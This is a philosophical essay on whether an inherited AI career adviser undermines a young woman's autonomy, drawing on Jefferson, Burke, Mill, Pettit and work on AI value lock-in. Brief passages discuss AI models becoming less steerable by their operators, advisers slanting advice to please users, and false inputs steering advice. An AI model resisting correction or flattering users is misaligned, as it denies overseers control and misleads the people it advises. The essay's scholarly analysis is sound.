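Jefferson and Paine wrote about whether one generation has the right to bind later ones through debts and laws. Nobody has to obey an inherited AI, so their arguments don't apply to it directly. Kant's argument about guardians does, because it covers people who rely on a book instead of thinking for themselves, even though they don't have to obey the book.

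### What the living inherit

James Madison doubted Jefferson's theory. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), he argued that if nature gives the earth to the living, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe it to the dead to carry out the wishes that came with them. He added that some debts also benefit the unborn. A generation that borrows money to repel an invader protects its descendants too, and may fairly leave them part of the bill even if it takes more than 19 years to pay. Madison's condition was that the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced.

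Ines's town has had three generations of useful advice from the builders, and might owe it to them to keep the adviser running and consider its opinions. But it is hard to see how Ines could owe them her choice of career. Giving up music in return for help with housing forms seems to fail Madison's own condition.

Madison's practical objections apply better to an adviser. He feared that a constantly revised government would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would create factions. If Ines's town rewrote the adviser's principles every 19 years, every party would fight to include its own idea of a good life. Residents like her neighbour Rosa, who follows the adviser on purpose, would also lose the long record they could use to judge it.

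He also thought that society depends on tacit assent, meaning that people who do not object to established laws count as agreeing to them. Otherwise, anyone who grew up in a country would be free of its laws until she expressly accepted them, and even a majority could not bind a minority. This is a good argument about laws, because a society needs some rules that apply to people who never agreed to them. But a town does not need a default career for each 24-year-old. Ines's silence therefore counts as agreement only to the extent that she thought about the matter, and in variant B she thought about it very little.

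The British politician Edmund Burke made a different case for the past in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), where he accused the revolutionaries and their British admirers of replacing experience with theory. He suspected that each person's private stock of reason is small, and thought individuals would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Ines has never had a career, so if she insists on relying only on her own experience, she will have very little to work from, while the adviser may draw on thousands of careers.

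But Burke's argument gives less support to an inherited adviser than it seems to. He trusted institutions that people had built up and adjusted over a long time. Builders who fixed an adviser's principles in one generation came closer to doing what he accused the revolutionaries of. If every later generation had corrected the adviser after seeing how people's lives went, it would contain the sort of experience he valued, but in variant D the town has only one generation's theory, now 75 years old.

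### When survival is evidence

The best modern example in Burke's favour is the way Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes the method in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

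A cook who only boiled cassava roots would remove the bitter taste and avoid falling ill straight away, but enough cyanide would remain to damage her nerves or thyroid over several years. If she asked what the other steps were for, nobody could tell her, and she might sensibly skip them. She would be unlikely to connect her later symptoms with that decision. Henrich reports that the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the methods for preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa.

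These women act like Ines in variant B, and they are right to. Kant was confident that people learn to walk after a few falls, but they can only learn this way if they notice when they fall. With cassava, an independent thinker may discover her mistake twenty years too late, after her family has eaten the same food.

A practice's survival is some evidence that it is good, but only if bad practices are less likely to survive. Suppose that 50 of every 100 new practices are good, and that 45 of those last for 75 years. If people recognize and abandon most of the bad ones, perhaps 15 of the 50 bad ones also last. Then 45 of the 60 survivors, or 75%, are good. If people cannot tell good practices from bad, 45 bad ones also last, and an old practice is no more likely to be good than a new one.

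Cassava probably belongs to the first case. People prepared it in different ways, the worse ways harmed them, and the better ways had a chance to spread. Careers in Ines's town fit that case much less clearly. A nurse who should have been a cellist does not fall ill as a result, and may never tell anyone. In *On Liberty*, Mill wanted "different experiments of living" so that people could find out in practice what various ways of life are worth. Nearly everybody in the town follows the adviser, so there are few such experiments to learn from. The adviser's age is therefore mainly evidence that its advice is not ruinous, and it may have lasted because it keeps the hospital staffed.

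Mill accepted that other people's customs are "presumptive evidence" of what their experience has taught them, and thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before. But he warned that their experience may be too narrow, that they may have misread it, or that even a correct reading may not suit a person whose character or circumstances are unusual. Cyanide poisons everyone, so a cook has no reason to think that she is an exception. Ines does have a reason, because a rule that has served most people well may be a poor guide for someone who loves music more than they do.

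The adviser can partly answer this objection because it chose nursing for Ines in particular, which no custom could do. But its record across the whole town could still be good even if it advised would-be musicians badly.

The evidence also weakens when conditions change. Suppose changing conditions have a 2% chance each year of making a piece of advice wrong. The chance that it is still right is about 60% after 25 years, 36% after 50 and 22% after 75. If people keep comparing results and dropping what fails, an old practice has passed recent tests as well as early ones. If they stopped comparing fifty years ago, its early success becomes less relevant every year.

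How fast inherited advice goes out of date depends on the subject. The chemistry of bitter cassava is the same as it was centuries ago, while a shortage of nurses can end in ten years. But a farmer might introduce a cassava variety with hardly any cyanide, and women who did not know that the processing steps were meant to remove cyanide would go on spending days on them. The adviser gave the shortage as its reason for recommending nursing, so Ines can ring the hospital and ask whether it still has vacancies.

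Charitable trusts show how wrong old predictions can be. Lechterman describes the Englishman Thomas Betton, who died in 1723 and left half the income from his estate "forever" to ransom British slaves in Turkey or Barbary. That trade ended in the 1830s. Bryan Mullanphy, who died in 1851, left money for poor travellers passing through St Louis on their way to settle the American West, which was mostly settled within a few decades.

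Lechterman contrasts them with Marie Robertson, who gave money to Princeton University in 1961 to train students for government service. The university later spent some of it on preparing students for public service outside government, because the jobs had moved there, and her family objected. If Robertson thought that government agencies answer to voters in a way that private contractors do not, then she held a principle that the university no longer shared, rather than having failed to foresee the change, and she may have been right. Lechterman concludes that the living need not follow instructions based on plainly false beliefs, but have reason to follow those based on beliefs that are merely controversial. The dead may have been wiser, and even if they weren't, the living have to test their own views against theirs.

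Ines's form contains both kinds of judgement. If the hospital is now fully staffed, the builders' belief in a shortage is as outdated as Betton's slave market. Their view that young people should stay near their parents is more like Robertson's principle, and Ines might learn from arguing with it. But she can't do that unless she knows she is looking at an old opinion, and she can't tell that from the word "nursing" in a box.

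### Whether an adviser is worse than an upbringing

A defender of the adviser may point out that everyone's values come from somewhere. Ines's parents, her language and the town's laws shaped her long before she saw the form, and she chose none of them. If those influences leave her autonomous, the defender says, an inherited adviser is no worse for her autonomy.

This parity argument refutes the view that a value cannot be Ines's own if it came from other people. Historical theories of autonomy avoid that mistake because they make ownership depend on how she acquired the value. But two influences from the past can leave her very different room to respond. The table compares the adviser with three other inheritances.

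| Inheritance | Can Ines argue with it? | Does it adapt to her? | Can others interpret it differently? | Can the living amend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Not with dead writers, only with other readers | No, she picks the books | Yes, and the books disagree with each other | Yes, by adding books |
| Constitution | Yes, with judges and politicians | No, the text is the same for everyone | Yes, in courts and elections | Usually, by a slow procedure |
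| Upbringing | Yes, and her parents may give way | Yes, closely | Yes, other relatives, teachers and friends | Partly, but early effects can last |
| Town's adviser | It replies, but she cannot change its principles by arguing | Yes, closely | Hardly, because it applies its own principles | Yes, except in variant D |

A library could hold every forecast and reason that the adviser links to. But it would also hold the memoirs of cellists, and Ines would have to decide for herself which books applied to her. A constitution can outlive its authors by centuries, but lawyers and parties argue over what it means, and each generation changes it a little by doing so. Lechterman still has doubts about perpetual constitutions because they give the dead a monopoly, whereas the living can offset an old charity by giving to other causes. An adviser that nearly everyone follows is closer to such a monopoly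 than to a charity.

Parents know a child at least as well as an adviser could, but they die, and other families raise their children differently. The adviser gives advice as personal as a parent's, lasts as long as a constitution, and has no rivals to dispute its reading of the builders' principles. The parity argument therefore fails in variant D. It is much stronger where living people revise the adviser and the town has other sources of advice.

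Some older sources of guidance were harder to question. A girl in a village with one book, one priest and an unbending father would have had less chance to argue than Ines, who can question the adviser all night without anyone losing patience.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a reason to care especially about whether a person can answer those who shaped her. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argues that a child whose parents chose her genes to give her certain talents may find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life, because another person's plan is fixed in her body. In an ordinary upbringing, parents act through communication, so a teenager can demand reasons, reject their hopes and later revise what she learned from them. A child whose genes were chosen cannot dispute them in this way, or ever exchange places with the person who chose them. Habermas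 makes an exception for preventing serious disease, since the parents can presume that the child would agree.

Ines's position falls between these cases. The builders left principles that she can read and reject, whereas she could not reject a gene. But she cannot persuade the builders, and she may judge their principles by standards that the adviser taught her as a child. Under Habermas's exception, the builders could safely presume that all their descendants would want to avoid cyanide, but not that all of them would want to live near their parents.

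Critics reply that parents do much the same through upbringing. A father who makes his four-year-old practise the piano for three hours a day shapes her deeply, and disputing his choice later won't give her back that time. A woman whose genes were chosen to give her musical talent can still become an accountant. The important questions seem to be how far an influence narrows a life and how hard it is to undo, whether it works through genes or upbringing.

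A follower of Habermas can answer that the example only shows what is wrong with the father. That seems right, but it also counts against the parity argument, because an adviser that is no worse than some upbringings is acceptable only if those upbringings were acceptable too.

### How the law treats instructions from the dead

Courts have had to deal with the problem because people leave instructions along with their money. The English common law's rule against perpetuities voids some gifts that might take effect too far in the future. In its classic form, the rule requires it to be certain from the start that a gift will take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the giver made it. Suppose one of the builders left his house to his first great-grandchild to qualify as a nurse. That might happen more than 21 years after everyone alive at his death had died,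 so the gift would fail at once, however likely one was to qualify in time.

The rule against perpetuities lets an owner plan for people he could have known and for the childhood of the next generation. Many places have relaxed it. England now allows a fixed period of 125 years, and several American states have abolished the rule for many trusts.

A charitable trust may last for ever, but under a doctrine called cy-près, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible", a judge can change the purpose of an outdated trust to something close to the original. Lechterman explains that traditionally a judge could do this only if the purpose had become illegal or literally impossible. On a strict reading of that rule, a fund like Betton's, meant for captives who no longer exist, could go on growing. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, also lets a court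 step in when the terms have become impractical or wasteful. But somebody with an interest in the trust must first bring a case, so many outdated trusts probably never come before a judge.

In 1833 Mill proposed reviewing every perpetual trust after a fixed time, because he doubted that even a prudent man could foresee what would be useful twenty or thirty years after his death. He also feared that governments would raid the funds whenever they were short of money, so he would have let officials change only obsolete terms and required any new use to be as close as possible to the old one. Lechterman supports automatic review and suggests that officials could examine a sample of trusts, much as tax inspectors do, with extra attention to the largest.

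The same restriction would suit an inherited adviser. Reviewers could remove a belief about the hospital that had become false, but could not replace the builders' view of family life just because their own was more fashionable. But if the whole town had come to reject that view, the restriction would protect it too strongly. A donor's wishes have some claim on money because he once owned it, and the builders have no such basis for directing their great-grandchildren's careers.

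*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) presents a speculative design without any such review. A person leaves money and instructions to an AI agent, which starts acting when she dies and may continue indefinitely. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. No relative, court or company could overrule the agent, and people could shut it down only by a procedure she had agreed to while alive. So far, participants have only drafted and simulated such wills. One, who did not want to "look worse dead than I did alive", wanted an agent to retouch their photographs for ever.

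Hu and Long point out that people used to rely on the living to carry out their wishes after death, and the living could refuse. Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused, whereas a faithful agent would have burned them. A will that nobody can revise stays in force even if it starts to harm the living.

Their agents spend money and act for the dead, while Ines's adviser can only recommend, so she can ignore the instructions, as Brod did. Even in variant D, where nobody in the town can act as a trustee or judge, each resident who reads the reasons can still reject bad advice. If Ines has also reached variant C, she can no longer reject it.

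## Who holds power through an inherited adviser

If Ines can no longer reject the adviser's suggestions, somebody seems to be ruling her, but it is hard to say who. The builders are dead, the people who maintain the system may never have seen her form, and the machine cannot punish her. Nobody gives her orders, but some political philosophers think a person in that position can still be unfree, because her freedom depends on what others could do to her as well as on what they actually do.

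### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another if he has an uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, whether or not he uses it. The usual example is a kindly slave owner who leaves his slaves alone. They live as they like only because he lets them, and he could change his mind at any time. His good character doesn't end the domination, and neither does a promise to be gentle, since nobody can hold him to it. On Pettit's view, only an outside check on the owner's power can end it.

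Learning to want what the powerful want doesn't end domination either. IEET's *Freedom*, a blog post on Pettit's argument, gives the example of a prisoner who adapts his wishes to the warden's. If getting what one wants were enough for freedom, he could free himself without leaving his cell, which is absurd. So someone may still dominate Ines even if she is perfectly happy as a nurse.

Pettit holds that someone interferes with a choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses the example of a bicycle. Wrecking it removes the option of riding, slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option.

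Honest advice does none of these things. A true forecast of low pay leaves music as open to Ines as before, while a false one would misrepresent that option. But Pettit's account also covers what someone could do, even if he hasn't done it. If a person could put false forecasts behind the link on her form and nobody could stop him, he would dominate her today even though every forecast there is true.

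This argument may apply too broadly. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects that persuasive people can talk the gullible out of their savings, and it would be odd to say that every eloquent person dominates his gullible neighbours. Philosophers call this problem "cheap domination". If nearly everyone dominates someone, the word no longer identifies an injustice.

One answer depends on how easily the weaker party can leave. Frank Lovett, another philosopher in Pettit's tradition, argued in 2010 that someone who can easily leave is probably not dependent enough to be dominated. Ines can walk away from an eloquent neighbour. She could also walk away from the adviser in variant B, where she submits the form unread, but not in variant C, where she cannot decide without it. Anyone who controlled its advice in variant C could be confident, as the neighbour never could, that she would do what he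 wanted.

### Builders, operators and the machine

The builders do not dominate Ines, because they can no longer do anything to her. A father who threatens to disinherit his son has power over him only while he can still rewrite the will. After the father's death, the executor may have power over the son, but the father has none. The builders did choose principles that Ines would have no chance to oppose, but this is domination only in a weak sense that also covers anyone who plans a street or founds a school that people not yet born will use. She may still have a different complaint, about how far past choices should bind her.

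The people who run the adviser now are much better candidates for holding power through it. Suppose five engineers maintain it and can change its principles. If nobody else can inspect or reverse any changes they make, the engineers dominate everyone who depends on the adviser, even if they have never changed it.

Lovett and Pettit disagree about the remedy. Lovett thinks that public, reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people under them had no part in writing them. Pettit wants those people to have control over the rules. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its chatbot Claude (Prindle Institute, *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude's Constitution*). Outsiders can therefore compare what Claude does with what the company intended, which partly meets Lovett's standard. Under Pettit's standard, the document is closer to the slave owner's promise, because the company writes it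 and can rewrite it. But Claude's users can switch to a competitor, whereas Ines's town has only one adviser.

An unexpected advantage of Variant D, in which nobody alive can revise the adviser, is that the engineers cannot change its principles to serve their own purposes. A town that recovered the means of revision could correct the builders' mistakes, but it would also give somebody a power to abuse. It would need both the means of revision and an outside check on the people who use it.

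Even in variant D, living people could influence the advice by changing what the adviser reads. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay on chatbots' voting recommendations in Japan, describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. If publishers broadly block AI systems to protect their copyright, the systems lose independent journalism but can still read party websites, which exist to persuade. In Ines's town, a hospital manager who wanted more applicants could report a nursing shortage after it had ended. The adviser would apply its old principles to the false report and recommend nursing.

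Whether the machine itself could dominate anyone depends partly on whether it is an agent. Pettit and Lovett hold that only a being that acts intentionally on its beliefs and desires can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the harder case of warehouses where algorithms set the workload and cut slow workers' hours or dismiss them, and the workers usually can't contest the result. Ines's adviser can't penalise her, so even if it were an agent, it could interfere only by misrepresenting her options. Pettit accepts an internal restraint if it makes the powerful party unable to interfere, as a deep neurosis might. A design that made the adviser incapable of lying might therefore satisfy him, though someone would still have to verify that it worked.

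A machine could also become harder for its operators to control. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that AI models will become less steerable as they grow more competent and more aware of their situation, and that past some threshold, reversing a settled preference will take more and more retraining. These are predictions with proposed tests, not findings. If they are right, engineers who believed they could revise an adviser might find their town closer to variant D than they thought.

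### Domination without a master

Perhaps the adviser works like a custom, and nobody governs through it. Some philosophers think that norms and institutions can themselves dominate people. Sharon Krause describes her mother insisting that she take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Her mother was passing on a rule she had not invented, which presumably restricted her too. Ines's parents do something similar when they ask what the adviser thinks. Defenders of Pettit's view reply that such rules help some people dominate others but do not themselves dominate anyone.

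Dorothea Gädeke defends the idea that norms can dominate people, but she ties this domination to unequal standing, where a society gives some people less authority than others to speak for themselves. Ines's town gives everyone the same kind of form and the same right to cross out the suggestion, so Gädeke's account doesn't clearly apply. It would apply if the adviser steered daughters towards the wards and sons towards the council, and everyone thought this natural. Without such a hierarchy, it would be hard to call the adviser's influence domination without also calling the influence of the town's language and mealtimes domination.

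So in variant D, if everyone who supplies the adviser with information is honest, perhaps nobody dominates Ines. But if variant C also applies, she still can't fill in a form by herself. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described this kind of loss in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He feared that democratic peoples would come under a vast, mild power that looked after their pleasures and spared them the trouble of thinking. It would resemble a parent's authority, except that it would try to keep them children. He wrote, "The will of man is not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided".

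Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* sums up Tocqueville's fear as people becoming so comfortable that they have no will left to break. This fits variant C better than the rest of his picture does, because he was describing a government whose many small rules would constantly hold people back from acting, and Ines's adviser imposes no rules on her.

He also doubted that elections would solve the problem, since citizens might leave their dependence just long enough to choose their masters and then return to it. Suppose the town elected a board to approve every change to the adviser. The engineers would no longer dominate anyone, but if the service went down for a month, Ines's form would still sit on her desk. Conversely, in variant A she weighs the reasons and makes up her own mind, but engineers who secretly controlled those reasons could dominate her. A critic can therefore show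 that the adviser erodes her autonomy without showing that anyone dominates her, and showing domination would not prove that her autonomy is eroded.

### How the builders' values reach Ines

The builders have no power over Ines now, but their values could still reach her through the text the adviser learned from. A language model learns by predicting text, and in doing so picks up many of the writers' assumptions. If most of the text came from the great-grandparents' newspapers, letters and sermons, the adviser could treat steady work as obviously good even though nobody decided that it should.

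AI systems can already reproduce one person's outlook in some detail. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) describes a language model that researchers trained further on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In their study, readers of Dennett could not reliably tell its answers from his.

The builders could also train the system on written principles, for instance by having it grade sample answers against them and adjusting it to favor answers that score well. If a principle is broad, much of its interpretation will depend on the system's original training text. For example, the Prindle Institute quotes the phrase "good, wise, and virtuous agent" from Claude's constitution. If Ines's adviser were trained to be such an agent, its idea of wisdom would come mostly from what her great-grandparents' generation wrote about wise people.

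Lang expects that designers who give an adviser a fixed creed will stop it from learning from its users, in case its values drift. In variant D, this would be enough to preserve the designers' values, since the system would stay as they left it.

Retraining the adviser might also preserve its builders' views. Suppose the town updates it using residents' recent writing. Residents have been asking the old version for help with letters, school essays and wedding speeches for three generations. The new version would learn the builders' views from people who had learned them from the old one, and the engineers could mistake this for proof that the public agrees.

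By then the town would also find the adviser hard to replace, because the hospital plans its staffing around the adviser's suggestions and the schools prepare pupils for them. Anyone who preferred a different adviser would have to persuade all these institutions to change together, or else use a form that nobody else recognised. Residents asked to judge a replacement would probably compare its advice with what they were used to.

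### A loop between users and adviser

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen when an AI learns from its users while they learn from it. The paper defines lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish.

In their mathematical model, one adviser and its users all try to estimate the same unknown number, such as how many nurses the hospital lacks. In each round:

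1. Each user makes a measurement of her own, with some random error.
2. She tells the adviser what she now believes.
3. The adviser combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result.
4. She combines the announcement with her own measurements.

The user and the adviser each treat what the other says as independent evidence, although the announcement already reflects the user's earlier opinion and her next report already reflects the announcement. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and again in every later round.

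The result depends on how much they trust each other. A trust of 0.1 means treating a report as one-tenth as precise as it claims to be. The strength of the loop is

number of users × adviser's trust in each user × each user's trust in the adviser.

This is the factor by which the weight of an old belief changes each time it travels from the users to the adviser and back. At 1 or below, new measurements eventually win and everyone reaches the truth. Above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With 100 users, small differences in trust are decisive:

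| Trust in each direction | Strength of the loop | Weight of an early belief after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | About 1% of what it was |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Unchanged |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | About 38 times what it was |

A larger town would pass the threshold with less trust, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

In the model, the group settles on a number that depends too much on chance errors in the early measurements. The model does not predict that the builders' views will win. The loop would entrench the builders' values only if the adviser started with those values and its users had little to counter them with. In variant D, an adviser that learns nothing from its users has zero trust in them, so there is no loop.

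The model also leaves out most of the ways people correct mistakes, such as talking to other users or calling the hospital to check. It fits a question with one right answer better than it fits Ines's choice between nursing and music.

Qiu and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary, which the simulated people then used to revise their views. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. In one run, a divided group became almost unanimous after 200 rounds.

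This simulation shows that the loop can operate on opinions in ordinary language, but it is poor evidence about real people. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from the world. They also used one model for every role, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's biases.

They also looked for signs of the loop in the messages of 167,062 people who used ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in those messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. That variety fell over time among people using GPT-4, but rose on the main measure among those using the older GPT-3.5.

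The results for updates were more consistent. Each time the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in variety turned downwards on the main measure. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

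Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. People may have learned what each new version was good at and asked it about fewer things. The messages also record only what people brought up, so they cannot show that anyone's beliefs had become harder to change.

### How long values could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper on the website of the research organisation Forethought, that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it was strong enough to defend itself. AGI here means AI that can do mental work at least as well as people can. Institutions usually change because their founders die and their successors interpret the founders' aims differently, but digital systems need not die, and exact copies can check one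 another for errors.

Builders who have to work quickly could easily choose an adviser's principles badly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and they include value lock-in among the resulting challenges. People would have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, with little time for trial and error. As an illustration, they write that if the last century had run ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum during the Cuban missile crisis.

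Neither argument applies easily to Ines's town. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine an institution that can defeat its rivals, while her adviser can't stop her from deleting a word in a box. The adviser would last only if each generation kept using it.

There are also reasons to doubt that present systems will lock anything in. The messages that Qiu and colleagues studied came from three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 within about a year, so no single version had long to shape anyone. When Anthropic found that Claude agreed with users too readily, it changed the training of the next model. But replacement protects people only if the new model learns from something the old one did not influence. If the drops in variety came from updates, replacing a model could even strengthen the loop.

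Competition helps if people can compare advisers that disagree, but it helps less if the companies train on much the same text or win customers by pleasing them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses a model of an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. Such an AI slants its advice towards what the user would like to believe. A user who recognises the slant can correct for it, but she still learns less than she would from unslanted advice.

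Lasting lock-in through advice looks unlikely for now, because chatbots are replaced often and people can choose among several. Ines's town has neither protection, but it is reasonable to ask how that happened. If neighbouring towns had better advisers, its residents would need some reason to keep a 75-year-old one. The difficulty of switching might be reason enough, though perhaps not for three generations.

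### Queloz and Lang on personal advisers

Lang defends AI advisers that would learn what each user cares about and reason with her about it. Such an adviser might seem able to work from Ines's values without relying on its builders'. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz replies by drawing on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that liberal societies should prevent the worst evils, above all cruelty by the powerful, before pursuing the greatest good. He fears that powerful people could use personal advisers to manipulate users. He also argues that these advisers could help keep domination in place by presenting injustices as private problems of self-improvement.

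Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers the charge of manipulation by proposing that the adviser receive information only from its user once she starts using it. Outsiders could then influence her only indirectly, through commitments the designers had built in. He treats making companies comply as a separate matter, and admits that it would be hard to verify that an adviser was not secretly serving someone else.

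By Pettit's standard, the adviser is not separate, because a company that could let in other information without anyone noticing would dominate the user even while it kept its word. The restriction also comes late, because Lang's adviser starts out as an ordinary language model and has already absorbed the assumptions in its training text. Ines grew up with the builders' adviser, so even a perfectly sealed adviser that learned only from her would learn some of the builders' values. This reply therefore does not resolve Queloz's worry about manipulation.

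Lang's argument about evidence is stronger. Queloz points out that a user might find it hard to resist a personal adviser that told her she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang agrees, but thinks strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If 30 close friends and relatives told the user the same thing, or she found the pattern in her own diary, she would be right to take it seriously.

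That is a good answer if the occasions are a fair sample and she can look them up. But the adviser selects which occasions to mention, whereas friends can disagree with each other and she wrote the diary herself. In Ines's case, the adviser may also have prompted many of the occasions. If she said 132 times that she wanted a secure job, always after the adviser had recommended one, treating those remarks as independent pieces of evidence would be the mistake that Qiu and colleagues model.

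The built-in commitments are a harder problem because, Lang argues, no adviser can work without some. It needs logic to notice a contradiction, standards for judging evidence, and a theory of how people's values change. He compares many of these to the propositions that Wittgenstein thought people must exempt from doubt to have an intelligible conversation, and suggests that designers might disclose them.

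Ines could not reasonably object to the builders imposing logic on her, but she could object to a theory of how values change, because it affects which of her wishes the adviser takes seriously. Lang suggests in his original article that an adviser may demand more justification for a change of values that is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated. If Ines suddenly announced at 24 that she no longer cared about security, the adviser would have to decide whether she had grown or was having a bad week. Lang also argues that users cannot be free to personalise this part of the design. If Ines persuaded the adviser to adopt a new theory, it would have approved that theory by the standards of the old one.

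He is probably right that some commitments have to stay fixed, but this supports Queloz's position. Whoever sets the burden of proof has power over every user who changes her mind, and the builders of an inherited adviser set it. Disclosure would let Ines see the standard but not change it. Queloz therefore seems justified in demanding that the public be able to contest such norms. Lang accepts this demand, though he has reservations about how far democratic control should go.

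They disagree more sharply about politics. Lang says whether someone treats a problem as purely personal depends on her own values. A user who cared about political change could use her adviser to understand it better, while one who wanted only inner peace might treat oppression as a psychological obstacle. He is right that personalisation doesn't force people to ignore politics, but an adviser that talks to each person separately can hide a pattern from all of them. Suppose the hospital is short of nurses because it pays them badly. The adviser might give a hundred young people sensible personal reasons to train there, and none of them would learn that it was steering them into nursing to fix the shortage.

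Queloz wants personal advisers to recognise some civic burdens that nobody may use personalisation to avoid. Lang objects that an adviser that pushed belief in these burdens on its user would no longer be personalised. Lang is right, but the town could publish how many people the adviser had sent to the hospital, and what the hospital paid them, without changing anyone's advice.

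## Designing an adviser that leaves the choice with the user

Publishing what the hospital pays would help Ines's town notice what the adviser was doing, but she would still find "nursing" in the box. Several philosophers have designed advisers that would leave more of the choice with her. Some of these designs address step 3 of the argument, that the builders' judgement and values settle her choices. Others address step 2, that the adviser settles so many of them.

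### Advice by the user's own values

An adviser could work from the user's values instead of its builders'. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe software that would:

1. learn what the user cares about, from principles she states or from her answers to questions about what is right in different situations;
2. gather the facts that bear on her choice;
3. measure each option against her principles;
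4. recommend the option that fits them best, and rank the others.

One proposed adviser would always give its advice in the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Its proponents argue that it would enhance people's moral autonomy, because ignorance, haste and bias often stop people from living by their own principles. For example, someone may want to recycle a cup but not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin will go.

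The person with the cup has one clear aim, while Ines has several that conflict. Suppose the adviser scores her two options out of 10 on the things she says she cares about:

| | Nursing | Conservatoire |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 2 | 10 |
| Staying near her parents | 10 | 2 |
| Secure income | 9 | 3 |

If Ines gives music 50% of the weight, her parents 30% and income 20%, the conservatoire beats nursing by 6.2 to 5.8. If she gives music and her parents 40% each and leaves income at 20%, nursing wins by 6.6 to 5.4. Few people could say which set of weights describes them, and Ines might give the first after a concert and the second after a visit home. Either recommendation would follow from her own values, but whoever wrote the questions could influence which one she got.

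Giubilini and Savulescu would also let a panel of moral experts set limits, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal. Experts could write whole versions of the adviser, such as one for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires in a particular case. Giubilini and Savulescu hope the adviser might also persuade people, helping them develop more objective moral codes. In an inherited adviser, the experts would be long dead. Their ban on theft would do no harm, but an adviser that persuaded people to adopt their idea of moral development would be much like the one Ines already has.

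Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this design leaves the user too passive. She supplies her values and accepts or rejects the result, but need not understand how her values led to it. If the machine broke down, she might decide little better than before she had it. They also doubt that she would keep questioning her values once the machine was using them.

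Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to make people think again. A utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give half her income to charity might settle on a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. But this works only when the advice is surprising, and nobody in Ines's town would be surprised if a young woman's form recommended nursing. The design therefore helps somewhat with step 3 but does very little about step 2.

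### Questions instead of answers

The assistant that Lara and Deckers propose gives the user the first and last word. Ines would begin by writing her own answer and her reason for it, perhaps "nursing, because I owe it to my parents". The assistant would then help her examine:

- **the facts**, such as whether her parents need help and whether a nurse's shifts would leave her time to give it;
- **the concepts**, such as what she means by "owe";
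- **the logic**, such as whether the same reason would oblige her brother to stay;
- **the ethical debate**, including where her view departs from common opinion;
- **her own state**, such as whether she is hungry or short of sleep.

Once the user had decided, the adviser would suggest how to carry out the decision. An earlier teaching program worked similarly. It told the story of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted his doctors to stop treating him, through interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and his doctor. Every so often it asked the user whether the doctors should let him die, and then offered another point of view.

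In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) favour this kind of design because of how people learn from one another. If Sonja takes Rahij's word that it is raining, her knowledge depends on his reliability, but if he points out of the window, she can rely on her own eyes. Similarly, if Ines found out that the adviser's builders had mainly wanted to staff the hospital, she would have reason to doubt everything she had taken on its word, but not what it had led her to work out for herself.

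Pointing has limits, and a Socratic adviser would still have to tell Ines many facts she cannot see for herself, such as how many nurses the town will need in twenty years. It would also take time, which is reasonable for choosing a career but excessive for a monthly housing form.

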